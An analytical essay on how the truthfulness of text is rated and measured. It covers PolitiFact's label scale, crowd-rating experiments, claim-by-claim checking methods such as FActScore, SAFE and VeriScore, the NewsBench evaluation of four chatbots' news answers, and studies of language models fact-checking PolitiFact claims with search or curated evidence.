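| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or misuses context |
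| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

On PolitiFact's scale, the steps from True to Mostly False depend heavily on what a statement leaves out, while the step from False to Pants on Fire depends on how absurd the statement is. The rating also depends on evidence, because PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker. If a statement contains several claims, the editors look at each and then choose an overall label, without a formula for combining them.

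The definitions have also changed. In Adair's *Behind the Meter* (2007), a Half True statement was "accurate" but incomplete, whereas by 2013 it was only partly accurate. PolitiFact renamed Barely True to Mostly False, partly because a Republican campaign committee that had received a Barely True announced that PolitiFact had found its claim true (Adair, *PolitiFact at 15*, 2022). Pants on Fire began as a joke. Holan's *10 years of fact-checking* (2017) says that editors originally chose labels by which one a statement "felt" like. They later adopted official definitions and four standard questions, one of which is how PolitiFact has rated similar claims before.

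The labels have an order, but nobody knows the distances between them. Numbering them from 0 for Pants on Fire to 5 for True makes every step equal. Suppose one checker rates a claim True and another rates it False, while both rate a second claim Half True. With equal steps, both claims average 3. But the second claim would score higher if Half True were slightly closer to True, and lower if it were slightly closer to False. We can't use the average to tell which claim is more truthful until someone decides how far apart the labels are.

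Avoiding averages can also hide differences between sets of ratings. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) compares a statement that gets four ratings of Pants on Fire and six of False with one that gets six of False and four of True. The most common rating and the median are False for both statements, but the averages are 0.6 and 2.6, a difference most people would want a score to show.

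Other checkers divide the scale differently. Media Bias/Fact Check's *MBFC Fact Checks* uses only four ratings (True, Mostly True, Mostly False and Blatant Lie) and deliberately omits Half True. A model that converts another organisation's labels to these ratings can therefore only approximate Half True.

### How the choice of scale changes people's ratings

Roitero and colleagues also tested whether the choice of scale changes people's ratings. About 600 American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, rated 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Ten workers rated each statement on a three-level scale, ten others on a six-level scale like PolitiFact's, and another ten with a slider from 0 to 100.

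The slider added little precision. Multiples of 10 made up 35% of its ratings, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100. Workers failed the quality checks more often with the slider (22%) than with three levels (12%). Agreement among workers was very low on every scale (alpha between 0.07 and 0.13), and their average ratings matched the experts' labels about equally well on all three.

Average ratings of the same statements correlated between scales at only about 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones. Roitero and colleagues read this as a sign that people judge a statement differently when the scale changes. But different workers used each scale, and their low agreement with one another could explain most of the result. If alpha is 0.1, the expected correlation between two groups of ten people using the *same* scale is about (10 × 0.1) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1), or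 0.53, by a standard formula. The direction of the ratings is better evidence that the scale matters, since averages leaned towards false on the three-level scale and towards true on the other two.

Workers' average ratings did not reliably distinguish neighbouring PolitiFact labels, such as Pants on Fire and False. When Roitero and colleagues merged the six labels into two groups, the ratings clearly separated the groups on every scale. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) reports a similar improvement from merging labels for statements about COVID-19. If these results carry over to readers of web pages, a scorer with two or three levels would lose little that readers could use. In TRACE's training data, a BBC article scores 0.83 with stray punctuation and 0.86 with repeated words.

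Another option is to use several scales instead of one. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers rated political statements for overall truthfulness and, separately, for correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, informativeness and the speaker's trustworthiness. This separates correctness from completeness, which PolitiFact's labels combine. On these scales, TRACE's training scores come closest to trustworthiness multiplied by comprehensibility.

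### Twenty claims and three rules

Even if a scorer judges every claim correctly, it still has to combine the verdicts. Suppose a news article about the Arden Bridge makes 20 claims. Its headline claim is that the council closed the bridge because it was about to collapse. The engineers found cracks but no danger of collapse, and the council closed the bridge for repairs. The article also gives the opening year as 1962 instead of 1964. The other 18 claims are correct.

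The simplest rule gives each claim equal weight. FActScore, a common measure of the accuracy of AI-written text, does this by dividing the number of supported facts by the total (*OpenFActScore*, 2025). Wanner and colleagues propose two alternatives that use only the vital claims. One is the share of vital claims that are correct, and the other fails any text with a false vital claim. Suppose four claims in the article are vital: that the bridge is closed, since when, why, and for how long. The table compares the article with another whose only errors are two wrong dates, neither of them vital.

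| Rule | False central claim and one wrong date | Two wrong dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims correct | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| Share of vital claims correct | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% | 4 ÷ 4 = 100% |
| Any false vital claim fails the article | Fail | Pass |

Equal weighting gives both articles 90%, although only one would leave readers with a false idea of why the bridge closed. Similarly, in Wanner and colleagues' experiment, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by only about 5% to 7%. Equal weighting is also easy to exploit, since adding 20 true but trivial claims to the article would raise its score from 90% to 95%.

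Failing an article for any vital error solves that problem but increases the effect of the scorer's mistakes. Wanner and colleagues' open-ended answers contained about 11 vital claims on average. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, of texts in which all 11 are true. Under equal weighting, the same mistakes would lower an accurate text's score by only about five points. The strict rule therefore suits a very accurate scorer, or one that sends failed articles to a person for review.

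Both alternatives need a way to decide which claims are vital. Wanner and colleagues have a language model rank the claims by their importance to the user's question, ignoring whether they are correct. But a web page doesn't come with a question, and different readers have different questions.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) ranks the facts that a good answer should include, and the ranking can change with the reader's question. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the bridge's opening year has a salience of 3, and the reason for its closure has a salience of 5. If a reader asks why the bridge is closed, the year might have a relevance of 1 and the reason 5, giving importance scores of 0.25 and 1. If a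 reader asks how old the bridge is, the relevance ratings swap, and the scores become 0.75 for the year and 0.5 for the reason.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a method that weights a fact by how many strong language models mention it in their own answers to the question. This works best for well-known topics. If a newspaper has just uncovered something that no model has learned, the most important claim in its article could get the least weight.

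When a page has no question attached, the headline is a reasonable guide to what is vital, because it is the claim most readers will see. A scorer could also let readers choose the question, and show the false claims next to the score. A reader who sees "90%: wrong about why the bridge closed" can judge how much the error matters.

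## Checking a text claim by claim in the NewsBench study

Every rule for combining verdicts needs a list of the text's claims and a verdict on each one. The methods for producing both come mainly from research on checking chatbot answers, but they work the same way on a web page. NewsBench, which the company Forum AI released in May 2026, applies them to about 12,500 chatbot answers about the news.

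### FActScore and SAFE

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known early method. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each) and looked for support in Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse to check, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human annotators found support for 42% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58% of those from ChatGPT and 71% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web.

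The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies and Wikipedia, where pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, but much less well for news.

Min and colleagues also automated the process. The automated version came within two percentage points of the human score for a chatbot as a whole, but its individual verdicts may be less accurate, since wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared its verdicts with those of people who could use the whole web. The two matched on only 70% of 786 facts, mainly because the automated version checked a single Wikipedia page. For example, the director of *The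 Devil's Advocate* isn't listed on the page for the actor Lanny Flaherty, so a correct statement about the director counted as unsupported.

SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. A language model splits the text into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops the irrelevant ones, and runs several searches on each remaining fact before giving a verdict. VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts and cost about a twentieth as much as the raters did. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times.

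If that sample was typical, and if SAFE and the raters were always right when they agreed, SAFE's accuracy was 93% (72% + 0.76 × 28%) and the raters' was at most 79%. Both figures are upper limits, because SAFE and the raters sometimes make the same mistake. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's word "superhuman", saying it might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

SAFE's accuracy also depends heavily on the material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested it on sentences from long research reports written by AI. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, SAFE judged 55.9% of them correctly, slightly worse than marking every sentence supported (about 60%). It uses only the snippets a search engine returns, while the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. DeepFact-Eval, a newer agent that searches each document it finds for answers to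 detailed questions, reached 83.4% with the same model and 87.2% with GPT-5. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because experts had revised the reference labels after seeing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons.

### How splitting a text changes its score

Later researchers found problems in how SAFE extracts claims, the step before the search. For *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) showed three people lists of claims that SAFE had extracted from various texts. The lists included opinions, trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and claims too vague to check. SAFE had also turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

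Overlap between claims can change a score a lot. Suppose an article makes nine correct claims about the invented Arden Bridge and then says that it is "one of the longest stone bridges in the county", when it is actually concrete. If the last sentence counts as one claim, the article scores 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If a program splits it into "is a bridge", "is a stone bridge", "is one of the longest stone bridges" and "is one of the longest stone bridges in the county", only the first is true, and the same article scores 10 ÷ 13, or 77%.

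Other sentences lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. A checker can't verify the parts separately, because the claim is about how they relate.

Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "he" refer to. Raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. But Song and colleagues had asked the raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and had designed VeriScore to produce such lists.

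Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScore counts every error against the text, including errors introduced by splitting it into claims. Better extraction hasn't removed the problem. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same texts and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

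### The experts behind NewsBench and their rule for "false"

Campbell Brown, a former news anchor and head of news at Meta, co-founded Forum AI to evaluate AI models, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). For NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues assembled 3,135 questions and prompts about politics and current events. They took 1,500 from Reddit, social media and forums. Experts wrote 750, many of them to expose rare failures, and the other 885 are synthetic. About a third of the questions concern current events, and Forum AI plans to replace about 500 every month.

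A model first extracts every potentially verifiable claim from an answer, and four filters then remove the bad ones. The examples here are invented.

| A claim must | Example of a claim that fails |
|---|---|
| Make sense alone | "It closed in March" |
| Be specific enough to check | "The bridge has had some problems" |
| Make a single assertion | "The bridge opened in 1964 and closed in March" |
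| Be faithful to the answer | "Engineers found dangerous cracks", when the answer mentions only cracks |

These filters address most of the complaints about SAFE. But a claim like "the Arden Bridge is a bridge" passes all four, so trivial and overlapping claims could still make errors a smaller share of the total.

NewsBench has two tiers of experts. In Tier 1, senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders set the standards and settle hard cases. In Tier 2, specialists apply the standards to individual answers. Tier 2 specialists with fact-checking experience also led the writing of the standard for factual claims. Forum AI chose panels with a range of political views so that neither side would dismiss the results as the other's opinion.

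The NewsBench experts mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it. They mark all other claims "true", including ambiguous claims and those on which informed people disagree, so "true" means something closer to "not refuted". They judge each claim by what was known on the date of the answer.

FActScore and VeriScore, by contrast, count a claim without supporting evidence against the text. Song and colleagues' annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that 55% were supported, about 3% were contradicted and 42% were inconclusive. So 55% of those claims are true if "true" means supported, and about 97% are if it means not contradicted. The low error rates in NewsBench are therefore not comparable with the high ones that Min and colleagues found in 2023. Chatbots have improved since then, but NewsBench also defines an error much more narrowly.

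The rule for unsupported claims matters just as much when scoring web pages. Marking them false would lower the score of a local newspaper that reports something nobody else has covered. Marking them true would let someone invent a story about an obscure village and get a perfect score. Reporting them as a separate category avoids both problems.

### Agreement among the experts and with the AI judge

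Experts can't read 12,500 answers, so Wilde and colleagues built AI judges to imitate them. The judge for factual claims is an agent that combines OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. It sees the question, the whole answer and the date, and it can search the web. The researchers compared its verdicts with the experts' on about 200 claims, then had an AI coding agent propose changes to the judge's instructions until agreement with the experts stopped improving. They tested the judge on about 300 new claims and arranged for about 20% of these to be false. If the experts disagreed about a claim, a Tier 1 expert chose the final label.

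The table shows the results for this task and for the other things that NewsBench measures, each of which has its own judge.

| Task | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Judge's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true or false? | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Which of six types is the cited source? | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Does a state control the source? | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
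| Does a non-neutral answer lean left, right or neither way? | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Surprisingly, the experts agreed less about whether claims were true than about whether answers were neutral. This is partly because they followed a detailed flowchart to judge neutrality, while most of their disagreement about claims was over how strictly to read them.

An alpha as low as 0.39 can also occur when experts agree often. If about 20% of the experts' labels were "false", they gave the same verdict about four times out of five.

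Experts agree more when the claims are simpler or everyone has the same evidence.

| Study | What people checked | Evidence | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Facts in biographies | The whole web | 0.77 |
| Song and colleagues | Claims on many subjects | The same search results for everyone | 0.73 |
| Wilde and colleagues | Claims in answers about the news | The whole web | 0.39 |

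The first two figures use Fleiss' kappa, which is closely related to alpha. Zhao and colleagues' raters searched the web freely and still agreed well, so open searching can't fully explain the low figure in NewsBench. Claims about the news are probably harder to judge.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and there is evidence that experts working alone miss many errors. Huang and colleagues hid 143 sentences with known answers among those they gave to doctoral-level specialists, who each worked on reports in their own field. The specialists judged 87 correctly (60.8%). Only 23 of the 143 sentences had no planted error, so at least 33 of the 56 mistakes were on sentences that had one. Over three further rounds, the specialists reviewed verdicts and reasons from increasingly strong AI agents, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. When a specialist had been right and the agent was wrong, the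 specialist kept the right answer about five times out of six, so the specialists were not just deferring to the agents.

The NewsBench judge matched the final human labels on about 74% of the test claims. A scorer that always answered "true" would have matched about 80%, though its macro F1 would have been only 0.44. Wilde and colleagues' reported averages imply that the judge rejected roughly 77% of the false claims but also roughly 27% of the true ones. Amatya and colleagues found a similar weakness in VeriScore. On claims where two human annotators agreed, its verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that a program that requires support will reject a true claim if its search fails to find any.

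Some of the NewsBench judge's apparent mistakes were actually mistakes by the experts. Tier 1 fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that 60% of the judge's verdicts were either correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including the verdicts that the experts had agreed with from the start, Wilde and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

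These figures are consistent if the experts agreed with about 62 of every 100 "false" verdicts. The review then upheld 60% of the other 38, or 23, which leaves 15 that were wrong. But the review was more lenient than the experts' rule, which counts an ambiguous claim as true, so a judge that calls one false is wrong even if there was a reason for the verdict. The review also covered only one kind of disagreement, so it doesn't measure how many false claims the judge accepted.

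### Four chatbots in May 2026

Wilde and colleagues gave all the questions to four models, with web search available and high reasoning effort. They gave each model the same instruction to be accurate and concise and to say when it was uncertain. The results are for the versions available on May 10, 2026.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims judged false | 0.85% | 3.07% | 4.30% | 3.62% |
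| Answers with at least one false claim | 8.9% | 24.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| Claims per answer | 13.9 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Source quality (0–100) | 74.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 73.7 |
| Answers judged neutral | 74.8% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 70.1% |

When GPT-5.5's answers failed the neutrality test and had a clear direction, they leaned left 15.5 times as often as right. The ratio was 12.7 for Claude and 4.9 for Gemini. For Grok, such answers leaned right 4.2 times as often as left.

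Many of the factual errors were small but would be hard for a reader to notice. Forum AI's launch post, *Introducing NewsBench*, mentions stock prices off by a few dollars and market dates off by a day. Other errors were more serious. Gemini gave the 2026 premium increase for some health insurance in Arkansas as 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained an error, compared with about 30% of all answers.

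AI judges assessed the answers that the launch post calls "expert-judged." The post reports 86% agreement between these judges and the experts, but in the final test, agreement on factual claims was about 74%.

Models that cited better sources were not consistently more accurate. Claude had the best sources, but 41% of its answers contained a false claim, while GPT-5.5 had the fewest false claims and only the third-best sources. NewsBench scores sources by their type and whether a state controls them, not by whether they support the claim, so a model can score well on sources even if it misreads them. For example, Claude attributed two quotes about Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

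Four models are too few to establish how source quality and accuracy are related in general. A better test would compare answers by the same model to see whether those with better sources contain fewer errors. The result does show that a scorer shouldn't rely on the quality of a page's citations instead of checking its claims.

### From a claim's error rate to a page's

Of Claude's claims, 4.3% were false. If errors were independent, 53% of answers with 17 claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.957¹⁷ ≈ 0.53). The observed share was 41%, and there was a similar gap for the other models.

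| | Expected if errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 42.9% |

Zhao and colleagues found that errors clustered little within biographies by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An error made another error in the next fact slightly more likely (a correlation of about 0.1), and the effect had almost disappeared one fact later. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, which is that errors cluster, for example because a model misunderstands a question and then gets several things wrong.

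Differences in length could produce most of the gap without any clustering. Suppose half of Claude's answers made 4 claims and the other half made 30, which still averages 17. With independent errors, 16% of the short answers and 73% of the long ones would contain a false claim, for an average of 45%. Some questions are also harder than others, which would lower that average further.

Length affects the ranking too. Claude had a higher false-claim rate than Grok, but more of Grok's answers contained an error because it made more claims in each. If Gemini had made 19 claims per answer, as Grok did, and kept its own error rate, an expected 45% of its answers would have contained an error instead of 30%. Longer answers may also contain more errors per claim. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 500 words instead of 100, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% to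 90.5%, apparently because the longer biographies included facts on which the model was less reliable.

VeriScore offsets this advantage of short texts by combining two measures into an F1 score: precision, the share of claims that are supported, and a form of recall that reaches 1 only when the text has a set number of supported claims. If that number is 20, a text with 2 claims, both supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18. A text with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. This makes sense for answers to questions that call for detail, but on the web it would penalise short news items for being short, so a scorer of pages should report the number of claims next to the error rate instead.

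### How far to trust the judge

The false-claim rates in NewsBench are small compared with the error rate its judge could have. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and that the judge catches 8 of them but also wrongly rejects 1% of the true ones. It then calls about 18 claims false, although 10 of those are true, and the measured rate is 1.8% instead of 1%.

The judge rejected about 27% of the true test claims, not 1%. If it had rejected true claims at that rate throughout the study, the false-claim rates would all have been above 25%. So either the true claims in the test must have been much harder to judge than typical claims, or the judge must have rejected claims less readily when it produced the final results. Either way, nobody can use the test to correct the published rates.

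The judge marked only 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims as false, so it wrongly rejected at most about that share. If its rate of wrong rejections was similar for all four models, such mistakes would explain only a small part of the 4.3% of Claude's claims it marked as false.

The judge may not have treated all the models' answers alike, because GPT-5.5 is part of the judge. If GPT-5.5 learned something false in training, it could repeat the error in its answer and the judge could miss it, whereas the judge might notice a different error in an answer by Claude. Searching the web reduces this risk only when the judge decides to search, and even then the judge may find and trust the same pages that GPT-5.5 used for its answer. The test claims came from all the major model families, but Wilde and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy for each family.

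Only strong favouritism by the judge could explain GPT-5.5's whole lead. If GPT-5.5 were as inaccurate as Gemini, the judge would have had to miss about 72% of the false claims in GPT-5.5's answers that it would have caught in Gemini's, or reject far more of Gemini's true claims than of GPT-5.5's. That seems unlikely, so GPT-5.5 was probably the most accurate of the four, but its lead may be smaller than the table suggests. The order of Claude, Gemini and Grok is less certain because their rates are close.

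Repeating the judging with a model from another company would show how much the choice of judge matters. When Amatya and colleagues replaced one AI judge with another in a different test, up to a third of the labels changed. But two AI judges can make the same mistake, so people should also check a random sample of the claims that the judge accepted. If GPT-5.5 were as inaccurate as Gemini and the judge had missed the difference, a sample of 500 accepted GPT-5.5 claims would contain about 11 false ones. If the judge misses only a quarter of false claims, as in the test, the sample would contain one or two.

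## Reasoning, web search and curated evidence compared on PolitiFact claims

The NewsBench judge both reasons and searches the web, so its results can't show how much each ability contributes. DeVerna and colleagues tested the abilities separately in a study released in November 2025. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models did this from memory alone and with several kinds of help.

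Hoes and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only labels were true and false, but on the full scale its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on the label. Quelle and Bovet (2024) improved true-or-false verdicts by adding Google search, but accuracy for individual labels on the full scale still ranged from 0% to 86%.

### The claims and the four conditions

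In the closed-book condition, a model received a claim, the name of whoever made it, and definitions of PolitiFact's six labels, then chose a label or answered "not enough information". One claim, from Facebook posts, was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. Four of the models were reasoning models, and four, including one of the reasoning models, could search the web.

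For the curated condition, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarise each PolitiFact article in a paragraph. They stored 24,451 summaries in a database. For each claim, a program looked up the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. They tested every model with and without summaries.

The main comparison uses the 6,137 claims for which every model returned a valid answer. Most of the models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

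### What reasoning and search added

The table shows macro F1 for most of the models.

| Model | Extra ability | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | – | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
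| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

In the closed-book setting, the standard models had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3. Always answering "False" would give a macro F1 of only 0.08 but an accuracy of 31%, because 1,931 of the claims have that label. GPT-4o could tell the labels apart a little, but its accuracy was 27%, lower than it would have been if it had always answered "False".

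Reasoning models mostly scored slightly higher than standard ones. o1 scored 0.12 more than GPT-4o, R1 scored 0.06 more than V3, and o3-mini scored 0.01 more than GPT-4o, a mean gain of 0.06 across the three pairs. Gemini's reasoning model scored 0.03 less than its standard one. These pairs differ in more than reasoning, so even o1's lead may have another cause. The small gains make sense for claims that depend on specific facts. For example, a model needs a cost estimate to check the claim that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 each cost the American economy billions of dollars.

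Search helped much more, but only with OpenAI's models. It raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. Both Gemini models did worse with search than without. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and DeVerna and colleagues suspect that it had trouble retrieving anything useful. The model may still have searched when it gave no link, but its scores suggest that the search results did little to improve its verdicts.

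The summaries raised almost every model to between 0.8 and 0.92. DeVerna and colleagues report an average improvement of 233%, which is high largely because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o's rise from 0.26 to 0.90 is a 242% improvement, while GPT-4o Search's rise from 0.76 to 0.92 is only 21%.

### When the models abstained

With summaries in the prompt, models typically answered "not enough information" on fewer than 10% of claims, but the rate nearly doubled for claims that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire. The program also failed more often to find the matching summary for those claims, so the models may have given that answer because the summaries they received were about something else.

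DeVerna and colleagues counted an abstention as right if the matching summary was missing and wrong otherwise. The models did badly by this standard because they often gave a verdict without the matching summary, and many of their abstentions came when they had it. The summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, so if a model abstained on 10% of all claims, at most about three in ten of its abstentions could be right. The standard is harsh because it also penalises a model that answers correctly from memory when the summary is missing.

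Instructions can make a scorer more cautious. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge to call a claim supported only if the passages it cites establish the whole claim, and to abstain if they establish only part of it. DeVerna and colleagues' instructions let the models decide how much information was enough.

### The sources that search models cited

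OpenAI's two search models linked to at least one page in 59% to 72% of their answers. They cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government websites. PolitiFact was the most cited site, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also prominent. According to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources "Generally Credible".

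The sources also leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues scored each site by who shared links to it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). PolitiFact itself scored about −0.3. The lean remained after they removed PolitiFact, and after they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with another set.

They suggest that the models or their search systems may favour left-leaning sources, or that the lean may come from the web itself, for instance if accurate sources tend to have left-leaning audiences. One could distinguish between these explanations by running the same claims through an independent search engine. If the results included equally reliable sites with right-leaning audiences and the models didn't use them, the first explanation would be more likely.

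The measure describes a site's audience rather than its content, so it can't show that any verdict was unfair. Showing that would require comparing the models' errors on claims by Democrats with those on claims by Republicans.

### Copying the published verdict

Without summaries, the search models linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, which contains the verdict used as the correct answer, in 44% to 46% of their answers. With summaries, GPT-4o Search did so in 59%.

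By a rough calculation, copying PolitiFact's verdicts could account for nearly all of GPT-4o mini Search's gain from search. The model linked to PolitiFact's article 44% of the time. If it copied the verdict each time and otherwise matched GPT-4o mini's 27% accuracy from memory, its accuracy would be 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.27, or 59%. Its actual accuracy was 61%.

For GPT-4o Search, the same calculation gives 61%, well below the actual 77%, so the model must have gained something more from its searches. It may have found real evidence, but it may also have read PolitiFact articles without linking to them or found another fact-checker's verdict on the same claim.

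The curated summaries made copying even easier. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, such as "(PolitiFact verdict: False)", and the matching summary was among the top six for 98% of claims. A program that found the matching summary and copied its verdict would therefore be 98% accurate without assessing any evidence, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

Part of the shortfall comes from claims rated Pants on Fire, the lowest rating on PolitiFact's scale. GPT-4o Search, the best performer with summaries, labelled only 64% of these claims correctly, compared with at least 93% for every other label. It probably labelled many of the rest False.

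DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. I think the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the larger models can pick out a published verdict from a handful of summaries and repeat it. This would be useful on social media, where people often repeat claims that someone has already checked. But the lookup used PolitiFact's own wording of each claim, and it might fail more often on a user's paraphrase.

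A fairer test would give the models the facts in an article without its verdict. Deleting the label from the end of each summary would not be enough, because DeVerna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to focus on the article's main conclusion, so the remaining text could still reveal the verdict. Another test would replace the label with a wrong one and check whether the model follows the label or the facts.

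### Evidence with the verdict removed

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, ran a similar test. They took PolitiFact's articles on 2,982 claims, and three annotators removed every sentence they could find that stated or hinted at the verdict, about 18% of the text. For example, in an article about a photo that supposedly showed a crash in Eminence, Indiana, the annotators cut the remark that people were mischaracterising an old picture. A model had to work this out from facts such as where and when the photographer took it.

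| Macro F1 on five labels | Full article | Verdict cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The five labels were about equally common, so random guessing would score roughly 0.20. Llama and Gemma scored no higher than that, although they were given the right article.

The annotators may have cut some evidence along with the commentary. However, on a sample of 200 claims, their labels agreed well with one another's and with PolitiFact's (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71), which suggests that the remaining text was usually enough for a person to judge the claim. The agreement is weaker support for this if the annotators remembered what they had cut.

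These are small models from 2024, and the scores of larger ones fell less. Llama 3.1 70B, which worked through a series of questions about each claim, fell from 0.45 to 0.38. Current models would presumably do better still, but the results suggest that a model needs more than the right documents.

The view that documents matter a great deal has better support. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, two Llama 3.1 models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with documents chosen by human annotators than with the results of a simple keyword search. The models were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the documents. On climate claims from social media, the search results lowered accuracy by 19 and 24 points compared with no documents at all. However, many of the labels in that dataset can be guessed from the wording of the claims, which made answering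 without evidence unusually easy.

A model that relies on the documents it is given will also be misled by bad ones. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly called a claim false, then changed its verdict to true after reading misleading search results.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, measured this effect on 190 English claims, nearly all of them false. Shah used a language model to strip the verdicts from fact-checking articles, then changed important details in the sentences most relevant to each claim. Altering 40% of those sentences reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 80% to 22%, and altering 70% reduced it to 17%. Deleting 40% of them reduced it only to 56%.

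Some of that fall is desirable, because a model that has to judge a claim by an article should stop calling the claim false if the altered article no longer contradicts it. But this also means that someone who edits a web page can change the model's verdict as easily as Shah did.

*Context Shapes LLMs’ Retrieval-Augmented* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as prompts get longer and depends on where in the prompt the relevant evidence appears. DeVerna and colleagues found little difference between giving the model three, six or nine summaries, but each summary was only a paragraph long.

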